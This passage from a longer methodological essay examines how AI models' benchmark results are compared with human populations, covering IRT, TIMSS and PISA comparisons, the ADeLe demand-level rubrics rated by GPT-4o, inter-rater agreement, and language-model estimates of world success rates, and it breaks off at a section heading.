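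About 1,000 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered each half. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 983 sets of answers for the easier pairs and 976 for the harder ones. Lalor and colleagues discarded items that did not fit an IRT model or barely separated able workers from less able ones, leaving 124 of the 180. They then tested a neural network of a type that preceded today's language models.

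| Items | Network's accuracy | Network's percentile among the workers |
|---|---|---|
| Easier implications | 96.5% | 45th |
| Easier contradictions | 87.9% | 94th |
| Easier neutral pairs | 88.0% | 66th |
| Harder contradictions | 78.9% | 96th |
| Harder neutral pairs | 83.0% | 67th |

The network ranked lowest against the workers on the items where its accuracy was highest. Its 96.5% accuracy on the easier implications placed it slightly below the average worker, because the workers found these items easy too. Its accuracy on neutral pairs fell by five percentage points from the easier set to the harder one, but its estimated ability hardly changed (0.42 and 0.44 standard deviations above the workers' average), as it should, since the network was the same in both tests.

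The network's 45th-percentile result is much less precise than it looks. Every selected implication had a difficulty of about −1.9 or lower, so even workers well below average would usually solve it. Such items barely separate people near the average. With 28 items of difficulty −2.5 and discrimination 1.5, values typical of this set, the standard error of an average test-taker's ability estimate would be about 0.8. The range within one standard error of the network's result runs from roughly the 17th percentile to the 76th. The answer key was also open to dispute. On 28% of the original pairs, fewer than two thirds of the workers agreed on any one answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

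*PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen, 2025) used a far better human sample. The researchers gave four AI models the 88 mathematics items that TIMSS had released from its 2011 test for eighth-graders, and compared the models with 56 countries and regions. Each country or region typically had a random sample of about 4,000 pupils from 150 schools. TIMSS also publishes estimates of every item's difficulty and discrimination, so the researchers could place the AI models directly on the pupils' scale. For the 48 multiple-choice items, the IRT model includes a third parameter for the chance of guessing correctly. Since small changes in wording can affect an AI model's answers, the researchers ran each one with 11 versions of the instructions.

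GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, ranked first by both IRT and the plain percentage of correct answers. Its lead over South Korea, the best of the human populations, was statistically significant by percentage (p < 0.01) but not by IRT (p = 0.24), so Fang and colleagues rejected the "super-human" verdict that the percentages would have supported. The IRT result does not prove that the two were equal, however. The comparison was also with South Korea's average pupil, so even a significant lead would not have shown that GPT-4V was better than the country's best pupils.

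Elsewhere, the switch to IRT changed the order only modestly. Singapore and Chinese Taipei swapped third and fourth place, Gemini-Pro-Vision overtook Russia, and Hungary fell five places. Fang and colleagues attribute the similarity between the two rankings to the quality of the TIMSS items and expect larger changes on tests with items of uneven quality.

The mathematics of IRT is another reason to expect modest changes. When everyone takes the same items, the two-parameter model weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, regardless of its difficulty. The model therefore does not support the argument in Fang and colleagues' 2024 preprint that, on a test with one easy item and two hard ones, someone who solves both hard items is more proficient than someone who solves the easy item and one hard one. Adding a guessing parameter can even give the person who solved only the hard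 items the lower estimate, because the model treats a correct answer on a hard item as more likely to be a lucky guess if the person failed an easy one. IRT's correction for difficulty matters most when test-takers face different items.

Few existing tests allow a study like this, which requires a clearly defined human population, published items, and either the human answers or the item estimates. Among academic tests, Fang and colleagues found only certain years of TIMSS and PIRLS, a related reading study, ready to use. Other test owners keep their items secret, either to sell them or to reuse them in later years.

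AI models are a poor substitute for missing human respondents. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) explains that the precision of an item's estimated difficulty depends mainly on the number of distinct respondents. Asking one model the same question 1,000 times gives a better estimate of that model's chance of success, but the model still counts as one respondent. Difficulty estimates from a few hundred models would be less precise than those from a large human sample, and they would show how hard the items are for models, not for people.

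### ADeLe's dimensions and rubrics

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate items without using any human answers. Their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), rates how much each item demands on 18 dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5+.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (11) | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
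| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; formal sciences; applied sciences; customary everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The capabilities come from earlier classifications in human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Zhou and colleagues left out those they could not test with text alone, such as auditory processing. In the supplement to the version *Nature* published in April 2026, they acknowledge that every such classification reflects the assumptions of a culture.

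Atypicality is how unlikely the item, or something close to it, is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or on the internet, where a model might have memorised it. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. If an examiner combines ten simple sums into one item and requires all ten answers to be right, the volume rises but the demand for quantitative reasoning stays the same as for a single sum. A 19th number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

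Each dimension has a rubric, a written guide for raters. It describes the dimension in general and then each level, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example items per level. For the knowledge dimensions, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle-school, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the ratings with a logic puzzle. Given that every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E, the solver must say what follows about As and Es. The correct answer is that nothing follows. They suggest level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling, since the solver need not consider anyone's beliefs or intentions. The five knowledge levels should also be close to 0, because the puzzle is about letters and requires no facts. The full list of levels is called the item's demand profile.

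Their other example, the Sally-Anne test, is harder to accept. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to work out where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for mind modelling and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. By the designers' own rule of thumb, only about one person in a thousand should solve a level 4 item, but most five-year-olds pass this test, so the suggested level and the rule cannot both be right.

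### A language model as the rater

Zhou and colleagues built their battery, or collection of items, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law-school admission questions, olympiad mathematics, chemistry problems and medical calculations. They chose benchmarks on which models at GPT-4's level scored below 75%, to avoid having too many easy items. They started with 21,996 items and removed those that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, judged to be ambiguous, subjective or marked with the wrong answer. They also removed items on which two AI models disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct. This left 16,108 items.

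GPT-4o also did the rating. For each item and dimension, it received the rubric and the item, with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. Rating 16,108 items on 18 dimensions produced 289,944 levels. The human raters in the study usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one rubric, so one person would have needed about 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate the whole battery.

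Five of the authors checked GPT-4o's work on a sample. They drew 50 items for each dimension, with at least three at every level, and three of the five rated each of the resulting 900 pairings of an item with a dimension. Agreement among the three averaged 0.83 on an index called r_WG, where 1 is perfect. They then agreed on a consensus level for each pairing. They discussed the cases where ratings differed by two levels or more, and took the majority's rating in the rest. Agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86. (Zhou and colleagues call the 0.86 a Spearman correlation at one point, but their methods and detailed results give it as r_WG.)

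Agreement among the authors was lowest for knowledge of social sciences (0.70) and applied sciences (0.73), and it reached 0.91 for attention, verbal comprehension and natural sciences. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus was lowest for applied sciences (0.75) and highest for natural sciences and verbal expression (0.94).

### What agreement between raters proves

The usual formula for the index is

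r_WG = 1 − s² / σ²

where s² is the variance of the raters' levels for an item and σ² is the variance one would expect if they picked levels at random. With six equally likely levels, σ² is (6² − 1)/12, or about 2.92. If GPT-4o had put every item exactly one level above the consensus, s² would be 0.5 and the agreement would be 1 − 0.5/2.92, or 0.83, well above the 0.7 that researchers generally regard as good. An average of 0.86 could mean that GPT-4o was one level off on four items in five. It could also mean that it was two levels off on one item in five and right on the others. These errors matter because the designers wanted each level to be about ten times rarer in the population than the one below.

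The 0.86 also doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a person, although it is higher than the 0.83 among the authors. A consensus removes many individual errors, so a competent rater will usually agree more closely with it than with another individual. A fairer test would measure how closely each author agrees with a consensus of the others, and how closely GPT-4o agrees with that same consensus.

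The choice of index can decide whether agreement looks strong or weak. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) compared human and AI marking of students' written answers. On one yes-or-no criterion, the human markers' agreement was 0.935 by the intraclass correlation but only 0.147 by Krippendorff's alpha, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Probably almost every answer received the same mark, in which case markers would agree most of the time even if they paid little attention. The r_WG index also discounts chance agreement, but it assumes that random raters would use all six levels equally often. Most items in ADeLe's battery are at level 0 for mind modelling and spatial reasoning, so raters could agree on many of them by defaulting to 0. Including at least three items from every level in the sample reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

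Knowledge seems to be especially hard to rate. *KLEAR* (2026), a project that rates Korean exam questions by the knowledge they need and by how test-takers must apply it, compared a language model's ratings with those of two human raters on 60 questions. Agreement on application reached a kappa of 0.69 when the model also had worked reasoning for each question. That reasoning did not improve agreement on knowledge, where the ratings depended more on how strictly each rater interpreted the levels, particularly the middle ones. To decide whether a chemistry question is at undergraduate or graduate level, a rater has to know what chemists learn and when. Zhou and colleagues list gaps in knowledge among the reasons their raters disagreed, along with misunderstood words, cultural differences and possibly tiredness.

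Raters who agree may share a mistake. The five authors knew the project well, and the team had revised the rubrics over several rounds of trials with human and AI raters, so people new to the project might agree less when using them. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also tried two other models as raters, DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing the three can reveal quirks of GPT-4o, but not errors that all three make because they learned from similar text.

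An AI rater can also fail to distinguish between dimensions, even if it matches people reasonably well on each one. In *DETECT* (2025), a study of simplified German texts, AI raters scored each text for simplicity and for how well it preserved the original meaning. Their simplicity and meaning scores had a correlation above 0.8, compared with only 0.25 for the human raters. The AI raters apparently formed one general impression of each text and used it for both scores.

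Most of the correlations between ADeLe's dimensions are low or moderate, which suggests that GPT-4o distinguished between them. Two are above 0.8, and both involve the dimension "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction". Items that require abstraction may also require other kinds of thinking, or an item's apparent overall difficulty may have influenced both of GPT-4o's ratings. The authors' own ratings are little help in deciding between these explanations, because they drew a separate sample for each dimension, so hardly any item can have human ratings on two dimensions.

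The levels help predict which items a model will solve, which is better evidence that they mean something. For each of 15 AI models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from an item's 19 numbers whether the model would solve it. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen solved item a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 for unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model they trained on the full text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks (0.84) but slightly worse on unfamiliar ones (0.79). The ADeLe Team's summary reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure may be AUROC, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks.

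The classifier predicted AI models' successes on benchmarks it had never seen, which it could not have done if the levels were arbitrary. But this doesn't show that the levels reflect difficulty for people, because an item can be hard for a model and easy for a person. In the programming exams that Yan and colleagues studied, an AI model's difficulty ratings had almost no relation to students' pass rates. Zhou and colleagues themselves write that "there is no ground truth in the levels", and that human ratings are not a gold standard either.

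### From demand levels to an ability

Once the items in a battery have demand levels, a system's ability on a dimension is the level at which it succeeds half the time. When Zhou and colleagues graph success against demand for a dimension, they include only items on which no other demand is higher. A system that fails an item requiring little natural-science knowledge but a great deal of logic may still know the science. An item with science at 3 and logic at 5 is therefore excluded from the science graph, but can still count towards logic.

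The researchers illustrate the procedure with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model that Meta released in 2024. The graph for natural-science knowledge retained 3,785 of the 16,108 items, none of them at level 0 or 1. They calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and here falls from 100% towards 0% as demand rises. The curve crossed 50% at a demand level of 4.3, which is the model's ability score. The model would solve more than half of the items at level 3 and fewer than half at level 5.

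This estimate is much less sensitive to the mix of items than an average score is. Llama solved 62% of the items on the graph. If a test-maker repeated the 699 level 5 items 500 times, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level and its estimated ability would stay the same. The estimate also doesn't use other models' results, so it avoids the drift that affects IRT scales fitted to a collection of models.

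The dominance rule excludes nothing at level 5, because no rating is higher than 5. A level 5 chemistry item that also demands level 5 logic stays on the science graph, so a model that is weak at logic may appear to know less science than it does. The project's web page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, describes a stricter rule that requires all other demands to be lower. This would remove such ties but leave fewer items, and some dimensions already have few, such as mind modelling with only about 300.

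Guessing can raise an ability estimate because the logistic curve, unlike the IRT model that TIMSS uses for multiple-choice items, has no parameter for guessing. Suppose a system can solve 40% of the level 5 items and guesses among four options on the rest. It will get about 40% + 60%/4 = 55% right, so its estimated ability will be above 5 instead of below.

Estimates above 5 depend on what the researchers assume about items harder than any in the battery. To make the curve fall, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial data point with no successes at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. For a model that still solves most level 5 items, this point largely determines where the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, already solved 84% of the battery, so researchers need harder items to measure today's best models meaningfully.

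### Human answers or ratings

The main advantage of ratings is that they take much less work to collect than human answers. Lalor and colleagues' workers took about half an hour to answer 90 short items. At that pace, collecting 1,000 human answers to each item in ADeLe's battery would take about 90,000 hours, and probably far more, since olympiad problems take longer than pairs of sentences. Ratings are also available for items that almost nobody can solve. If one person in 10,000 can solve an item, a sample of 1,000 people will most likely contain no one who can, so it will not show whether the true figure is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

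Human answers can expose faults that a rater might miss. When able people fail an item as often as weak ones, the item is probably faulty. Lalor and colleagues removed nearly a third of their items after checks that included this one. A difficulty estimated from human answers also shows how hard the item was for the people who answered it, whereas a rating of 4 for logical reasoning does not show how many people could solve it. Unlike an IRT difficulty, though, a demand profile offers an explanation of why an item is hard, such as that it requires specialist knowledge or a long chain of reasoning.

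Researchers can combine the two. The linear logistic test model, an older form of IRT, treats an item's difficulty as a weighted sum of its rated features. Zhou and colleagues name it as an inspiration. Researchers estimate the weights from human answers to some items, then use them to predict the difficulty of items that nobody has taken. Romero and colleagues do something similar one dimension at a time. A language model rates their items with ADeLe's rubrics, using the items' text and scoring rules but no AI system's results. The researchers then calibrate each level with human success rates, which they first have to extrapolate from the people tested to the world population.

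## Extrapolating from the sample to the world population

The success rates in the five collections describe only the pupils, students and volunteers who took each test, but Romero and colleagues need rates for the world population. Survey researchers usually correct an unbalanced sample by post-stratification, which weights each subgroup's results by its share of the population. This requires results from every subgroup, and nobody has tested most of the world's subgroups. Romero and colleagues therefore ask language models to estimate the world success rate for each item.

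### Reweighting a sample

Suppose a sample is 80% group A and 20% group B, and an item is solved by 60% of the members of A and 25% of the members of B. The sample's success rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25%, or 53%. If a census shows that the population is 15% A and 85% B, the corrected rate is 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 25%, or about 30%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the 200 members of group B, out of 1,000 people in the sample, now carry 85% of the weight. The standard error rises from about 1.6 percentage points for the original 53% to about 2.6 points for the corrected rate. This increase is small compared with the 23-point error that the correction removes.

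Reweighting cannot correct for a group that nobody tested. Suppose the population also includes group C, people who never went to school, and the true shares are 10% A, 60% B and 30% C. Groups A and B contribute 6 and 15 points to the population's success rate. Group C could contribute from 0 to 30 points, so the true rate is between 21% and 51%, and testing more members of A and B will not narrow that range. A researcher who ignores group C and rescales the other two gets 30%, which is right only if people who never went to school do as well as the average of everyone else.

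The correction also fails when the tested members of a group are not typical of it. For example, the test might be online when only a tenth of group B has internet access. If 25% of those people can solve the item, compared with 10% of the rest of the group, group B's true success rate is 11.5%. The true rate in the original population of 15% A and 85% B is then about 19%, but post-stratification still gives 30%.

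This can easily happen in real data when a sample is reweighted by household income. Patel and Sandefur (2020), in *A Rosetta Stone for Human Capital*, put the test scores of 628,601 pupils from 80 countries on common scales and found that pupils from equally well-off households score much higher in richer countries. They predict that an Argentine pupil whose household has $8,000 a year per person, adjusted for local prices, will score nearly 100 points lower in mathematics than an Italian pupil with the same household income. That is about one standard deviation on the original TIMSS scale. Reweighting Italian pupils by income to resemble Argentina would miss this difference completely.

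Survey researchers can also use multilevel regression and post-stratification. They fit a model that predicts each subgroup's result from its characteristics, so the estimate for a subgroup with few respondents draws on data from similar subgroups. They then weight the predictions by population shares. Keio University's abstract for a talk on the world scale likens the project's validation to this method. Researchers can even use a regression to estimate a result for group C, but only by assuming that the pattern among people with schooling continues among people without it.

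### The language model's task

One of the PISA items that Romero and colleagues use gives the formula n/P ≈ 140 for men, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a pace in metres. Pupils have to calculate the walking speed of Bernard, whose pace is 0.80 metres, in metres per minute and in kilometres per hour. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he walks 112 × 0.80 = 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the PISA sample got this right.

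The researchers give a language model the item, its 19% success rate and a description of the PISA sample, and ask it to translate the 19% into the percentage of the world population that would succeed under similar exam conditions. The instructions list things to consider, such as differences between countries, age, health, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline. The model must end with the probability that a randomly chosen human in 2025 would answer correctly.

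Romero and colleagues call this "LLM-assisted post-stratification", but the model isn't required to divide the world into groups, estimate a success rate for each and add up the weighted results. Their example prompt also contains no figures on the ages or schooling of the world's population, so the model has to rely on its training for them. The researchers keep the short rationale the model gives with its answer so that it can be checked later. The rationale can reveal an obvious mistake, such as leaving out children, but it doesn't prove how the model reached its percentage.

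The researchers wrote 27 variants of each prompt, changing the order of the sections, the connecting phrases and the format of the numbers but not the facts. They gave these to five models released in 2025 and since overtaken by stronger ones: GPT-5 Chat and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Llama 4 from Meta, DeepSeek V3.1 and xAI's Grok 3. Each item can therefore have up to 135 estimates. Averaging the 27 variants reduces the effect of wording but, as in Meng's big data paradox, doesn't remove a bias they share. If a model overestimates how many adults remember school algebra, it will probably do so in all 27.

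### Predicting a whole sample from one of its parts

Nobody knows the true world success rates, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup of test-takers, such as women, younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone in that data set who tried the item. The natural baseline is the subgroup's own rate, unadjusted.

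| Data set | Models' mean error (percentage points) | Models' correlation with the true rates | Mean error with no adjustment | Correlation with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0–4.3 | 0.92–0.98 | 6.8 | 0.95 |
| PISA | 8.7–11.2 | 0.76–0.83 | Not reported | Not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1–16.4 | 0.53–0.71 | 12.9 | 0.83 |

The models did well on ICAR, where GPT-5 Chat more than halved the unadjusted error. DeepSeek's mean error was only 4.3 points, but its root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.5 points, almost the same as the 8.6 points with no adjustment. Most of its predictions must have been close and a few very wrong.

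On TIMSS, the adjustment either reduced the error slightly or increased it. DeepSeek and GPT-5 Chat had mean errors of 12.1 and 12.4 points, slightly lower than the error from using the subgroup's unadjusted rate, while the other three models had errors of 15.4 to 16.4 points. All five had lower correlations than the unadjusted rates. No unadjusted figure is available for PISA, so an error of about 10 points could be better or worse than making no adjustment.

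These comparisons are rough because the unadjusted figures are averages across subgroups (7 for ICAR and 87 for TIMSS), whereas the models' figures appear to pool every prediction. The sets of comparisons also differ. For the TIMSS models, the researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from 30 countries, and the unadjusted ICAR figures average 33 comparisons per subgroup, although only 25 ICAR items were in use.

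Pooling affects the correlations more than the average errors. If a model ranks the items perfectly for every country but predicts rates that are too high from one country's data and too low from another's, each country's correlation is 1 but the pooled correlation is lower. The drop from 0.83 to between 0.53 and 0.71 may therefore exaggerate how badly the models ranked the TIMSS items. Even on average error, though, the best model gained less than one percentage point.

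To look for an explanation, Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters according to how well the method worked. The correlation was about 0.59 in the first cluster, which includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. It was about 0.02 in the second, which includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, so the models' predictions were useless for ranking the items there. This difference would not have been visible from the mean errors, which were almost the same at 13.8 and 15.1 points.

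Romero and colleagues conclude that the method works where a population resembles the Western, English-speaking sources of the models' training text and gets worse as cultural distance grows. The lists of countries are suggestive, but the argument is partly circular because the analysis groups countries by how well the method performed, which was bound to produce one group with poor results, and then uses those results to measure cultural distance. Finland is also an odd member of a culturally distant group. For the strongest school systems, the researchers suggest that the models wrongly predict the order in which pupils learn each topic, which is plausible but has little to do with culture in general. Whatever their cause, the failures matter a great deal for a world scale, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method did best.

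### Why the world is a harder target

In these tests the subgroup is always part of the group that the model has to predict, which makes the task easier. If w is the subgroup's share of the full sample, then

full sample's rate − subgroup's rate = (1 − w) × (rate of everyone else − subgroup's rate)

Using a group's solve rate to estimate a whole population's gives an error of (1 − w) times the difference between the group and everyone else, where w is the group's share of the population. ICAR's main sample is 66% female, so if 50% of the women and 40% of the men solved an item, the rate for the full sample would be 46.6%. The women's rate would be only 3.4 points too high, although women and men differ by 10 points. ICAR's participants make up roughly a thousandth of one percent of the world population, so (1 − w) is almost exactly 1, and using their rate for the world would give an error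 nearly as large as the difference between them and everyone else.

The groups in these tests are also more alike than a sample and the world population. ICAR's younger and older participants all chose to take a reasoning test, and most were in the United States. Inferring the older group's results from the younger group's therefore doesn't show that a model can estimate the rate for a world population that includes infants, people with dementia and adults who cannot read. Predicting an international average from one country's pupils is closer to that task, and the method performed worst there.

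Romero and colleagues think larger models and better training data can plausibly overcome the weak TIMSS results. Newer models may well do better at predicting a sample from its parts, but to show that they also estimate the world rate better, researchers would need observed results from people whom the usual tests leave out. PISA for Development, a version of PISA for poorer countries, already provides some. It tested representative samples of 15-year-olds who had left school in Guatemala, Honduras, Panama, Paraguay and Senegal. Researchers could give a language model the success rates of pupils in those countries, ask it to estimate the rates for children out of school, and compare its estimates with the observed results.

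### How much the estimates depend on the model

Romero and colleagues also report "calibration" results for the estimated world rates, with errors and correlations in the same format as the validation. They label lower errors as better and credit DeepSeek with good accuracy on TIMSS. But the graph captions indicate that these results compare each model's estimate for the world with the observed rate among the people who took the test. A model that made no adjustment and repeated every sample's rate would get a perfect score. The errors are better read as the average size of the adjustment.

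| Average difference from the test-takers' rate (percentage points) | ICAR | PISA | UK Biobank | TIMSS | ReliabilityBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 4 | 16.8 | 24.6 | 25.0 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 17.3 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 43.2 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 36.6 | 44.5 | 10.3 |
| Grok 3 | 33.6 | 32.3 | 41.2 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

On ICAR, Grok 3's average adjustment was twice DeepSeek's. If both models lowered the rates, as one would expect, then for an item that 60% of ICAR's participants solved, DeepSeek might estimate a world success rate of 43% and Grok 26%. That gap is four times the largest mean error in the ICAR validation, where the two models performed almost identically, so the validation gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Three of the five models made adjustments of about 17 points, which is mildly reassuring,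 though this may be because they were trained on similar text.

The TIMSS and ReliabilityBench columns look strange. On TIMSS, four models made nearly identical adjustments of 43 to 45 points, but their estimates correlated only 0.07 to 0.44 with the pupils' rates. On ReliabilityBench, four models made adjustments within half a point of one another, with correlations below 0.3. Lowering every rate by the same amount would leave the correlation at 1, so these models must have drastically reordered the items. Models that disagreed by a factor of two on ICAR are unlikely to have converged like this by judging each item separately. A fault in the data or in the processing of the answers may explain the similarity. The TIMSS figures are based on only 57 answers per model. On ReliabilityBench, GPT-4.1 has about 10,900 answers and the other models about 8,100, so they probably did not all work on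 the same items.

Romero gave the data to analysts at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, who decided against using the world estimates. In *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, they call the extrapolation "too fragile for now" and instead compare AI models with the observed success rates of eighth-graders on 183 TIMSS questions. This means they can't compare the models with the world population, but they avoid relying on a language model's estimate of how people in general would do.

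### Linking tests that different countries take

Economists have estimated the world distribution of school skills without using language models. Many countries that have never taken part in PISA or TIMSS take a regional test, and a few countries take both a regional and an international test. Researchers can use the countries that took both to work out how the two scales relate, then convert the scores of countries that took only the regional test to the international scale.

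Angrist, Djankov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring human capital using global learning data*, linked seven testing programmes in this way to cover 164 countries with 98% of the world's population. They assume that the two tests being linked sampled the same population in each linking country, that they measure similar skills, and that the conversion reflects differences between the tests rather than peculiarities of the countries that took both. The last assumption is safer when many countries have taken both tests. For primary-school reading, the results correlated at 0.98 with those of a smaller project that linked tests through shared items using IRT. The World Bank has continued the series, and Our World in Data's *Average learning outcomes* (2025) presents its scores for 2010 to 2020 on a scale where 300 points represents basic skills and 625 represents advanced performance.

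An average for each country doesn't show how many of its pupils can do a given task. Gust, Hanushek and Woessmann (2024), in *Global universal basic skills*, therefore converted the scores of individual pupils. Their formula is

PISA score = (TIMSS score − TIMSS mean) / TIMSS standard deviation × PISA standard deviation + PISA mean

with all the means and standard deviations taken from countries that sat both tests. For example, if pupils in those countries averaged 480 on TIMSS with a standard deviation of 110, and 460 on PISA with a standard deviation of 100, a pupil with 370 on TIMSS would be one standard deviation below average and would get 360 on the PISA scale. Thirty-two countries provide the link between the two tests, and their average scores have a correlation of about 0.9.

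The evidence becomes much thinner outside the countries that took PISA or TIMSS.

| Source of each country's estimate | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| PISA or PISA for Development | 90 | 37% |
| TIMSS | 14 | 7% |
| Regional tests in Latin America and Africa | 20 | 5% |
| PISA in some regions only (India and China) | 2 | 36% |
| No comparable test, estimated from income, school enrolment and similar countries | 33 | 13% |

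No low-income country has taken part in the main PISA test. Each of the two African regional tests is linked to PISA through a single country, Zambia for one and Senegal for the other. Gust and colleagues checked the Senegal link against a study in which pupils in three countries answered items from both the regional test and TIMSS, and the two methods gave almost the same results.

China is the largest uncertainty. Gust and colleagues estimated that 18% of Chinese children lack basic skills. They combined PISA results for Shanghai with a national survey whose reasoning test had also been given to pupils in Shanghai. If children in rural China performed like those in rural Cambodia, the figure would be 69%.

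About 36% of the world's young people are not in secondary school, and most tests don't include them. In the five countries where PISA for Development tested such children, their median score was at the 33rd percentile of pupils in school. In a survey of mostly rich countries, young people who had dropped out averaged the 14th percentile of those who had not. Gust and colleagues assume the 25th percentile everywhere. They conclude that 67% of the world's young people lack basic skills, meaning that they haven't fully mastered the lowest PISA level, compared with 63% of those in school. Their assumption has little effect on this result because in the poorest countries most pupils in school lack basic skills too.

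In 2016, Patel and Sandefur made a more direct link by giving about 2,300 primary pupils in Bihar, India, an exam made up of questions from TIMSS, PIRLS and two regional tests in Latin America and West Africa. They kept the test designers' difficulty estimates and used IRT to work out what each child would have scored on every test. Because the same child answered all the questions on the same day, differences between countries or years cannot distort the conversion. The method assumes that translating a question leaves its difficulty unchanged. On these conversions, pupils in the poorest countries do worse than earlier links had suggested.

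Linked scores also provide a rough check on the language models. Suppose the PISA pupils who tried the walking item averaged 500 points with a standard deviation of 100, as in the rich countries that set the scale, and that exactly those above some threshold score solved it. For 19% to succeed, the threshold must be 588 points. Gust and colleagues estimate that the world's pupils average 382 points, and a standard deviation of about 100 is consistent with their finding that 63% lack basic skills. Only about 2% of the world's pupils would then solve the item.

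That estimate is probably too low. Many countries in the PISA sample average well below 500, and real items do not separate pupils so sharply. With a PISA average of 460 and an item discrimination of 1.5, the estimate would be about 8%. For an item that half of the PISA sample solves, the earlier assumptions give 12%, a reduction of 38 points, and the revised ones give 30%, a reduction of 20 points. Including infants and people with little schooling would lower the rate for the whole population further. DeepSeek's average adjustment of 13 points for PISA items looks small next to these reductions, even allowing for smaller ones on very easy and very hard items. The other four models' adjustments of 25 to 33 points are easier to believe.

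Linking cannot replace the language models for the whole scale because it covers only mathematics, science and reading among children and teenagers. It cannot estimate metacognition or how much school chemistry a 60-year-old remembers. But for the PISA and TIMSS items, it would give an estimate whose assumptions other researchers could check one at a time.

### Simulated test-takers

Other researchers use language models more ambitiously, as substitutes for human respondents. Romero and colleagues give the model a real success rate to adjust, whereas these researchers have it produce the answers that people would have given, then treat those answers as if they came from a sample of people.

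*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) works out when estimating human responses with a language model could be statistically sound. Its framework assumes that the model's training data is a random sample from the target population. The paper acknowledges that this is an idealisation, because real training text is a convenience sample. Many of the people missing from test samples, such as young children and adults who cannot read, also write little or nothing online, so the training data describes them mostly in other people's words. The paper recommends checking models regularly against new human samples, because populations change after the training data is collected. It also warns that a model can match the average response for the wrong reasons.

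*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models make societies look more alike than they are and get part of the pattern of differences wrong. This finding about norms may not apply to abilities. If it does, models' estimates for untested people will be too close to the results of the tested ones, and the estimated world success rates will be too high.

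Simulating students is also difficult because a capable model has to make the mistakes that students would make. Any current model can solve the walking item, but many pupils would stop after finding the 112 steps. A model simulating 15-year-olds has to reproduce this error at the right rate for each level of ability. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes models to imitate the errors that students of different abilities make. The researchers then plot success against ability for each item and use the curve to estimate the item's difficulty and discrimination. The method did very well against simpler ones, though on very small data sets. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) also estimates the difficulty of questions from simulated students.

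These simulations could complement the linked tests. The calculation for the walking item used an ability distribution from linking and a guessed discrimination of 1.5. Simulated students could provide a better estimate of discrimination for items that few people have tried, but researchers would still have to check the simulations against real answers.

Test developers try out new items by including them in a live exam without counting them towards anyone's score, then estimating their difficulty from the responses, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes. The candidates don't know which items count, so they have a reason to try on all of them. If an international survey of adults included a few dozen items from the world scale, researchers would have observed success rates for whole national populations and could see which language model's estimates, if any, were close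 to them.

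## Turning success rates into levels

After estimating what share of the world population would answer an item correctly, researchers can convert that share into a level. Romero and colleagues use a logarithmic scale, on which every step up divides the success rate by the same number, called the base. If the base is 10 and 3% of people can solve items at one level, 0.3% can solve items at the next. The designers of the ADeLe rubrics assumed a base of 10 for every dimension. Romero and colleagues' estimates instead imply bases from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume, which reflects how long an item takes.

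### Why the scale is logarithmic

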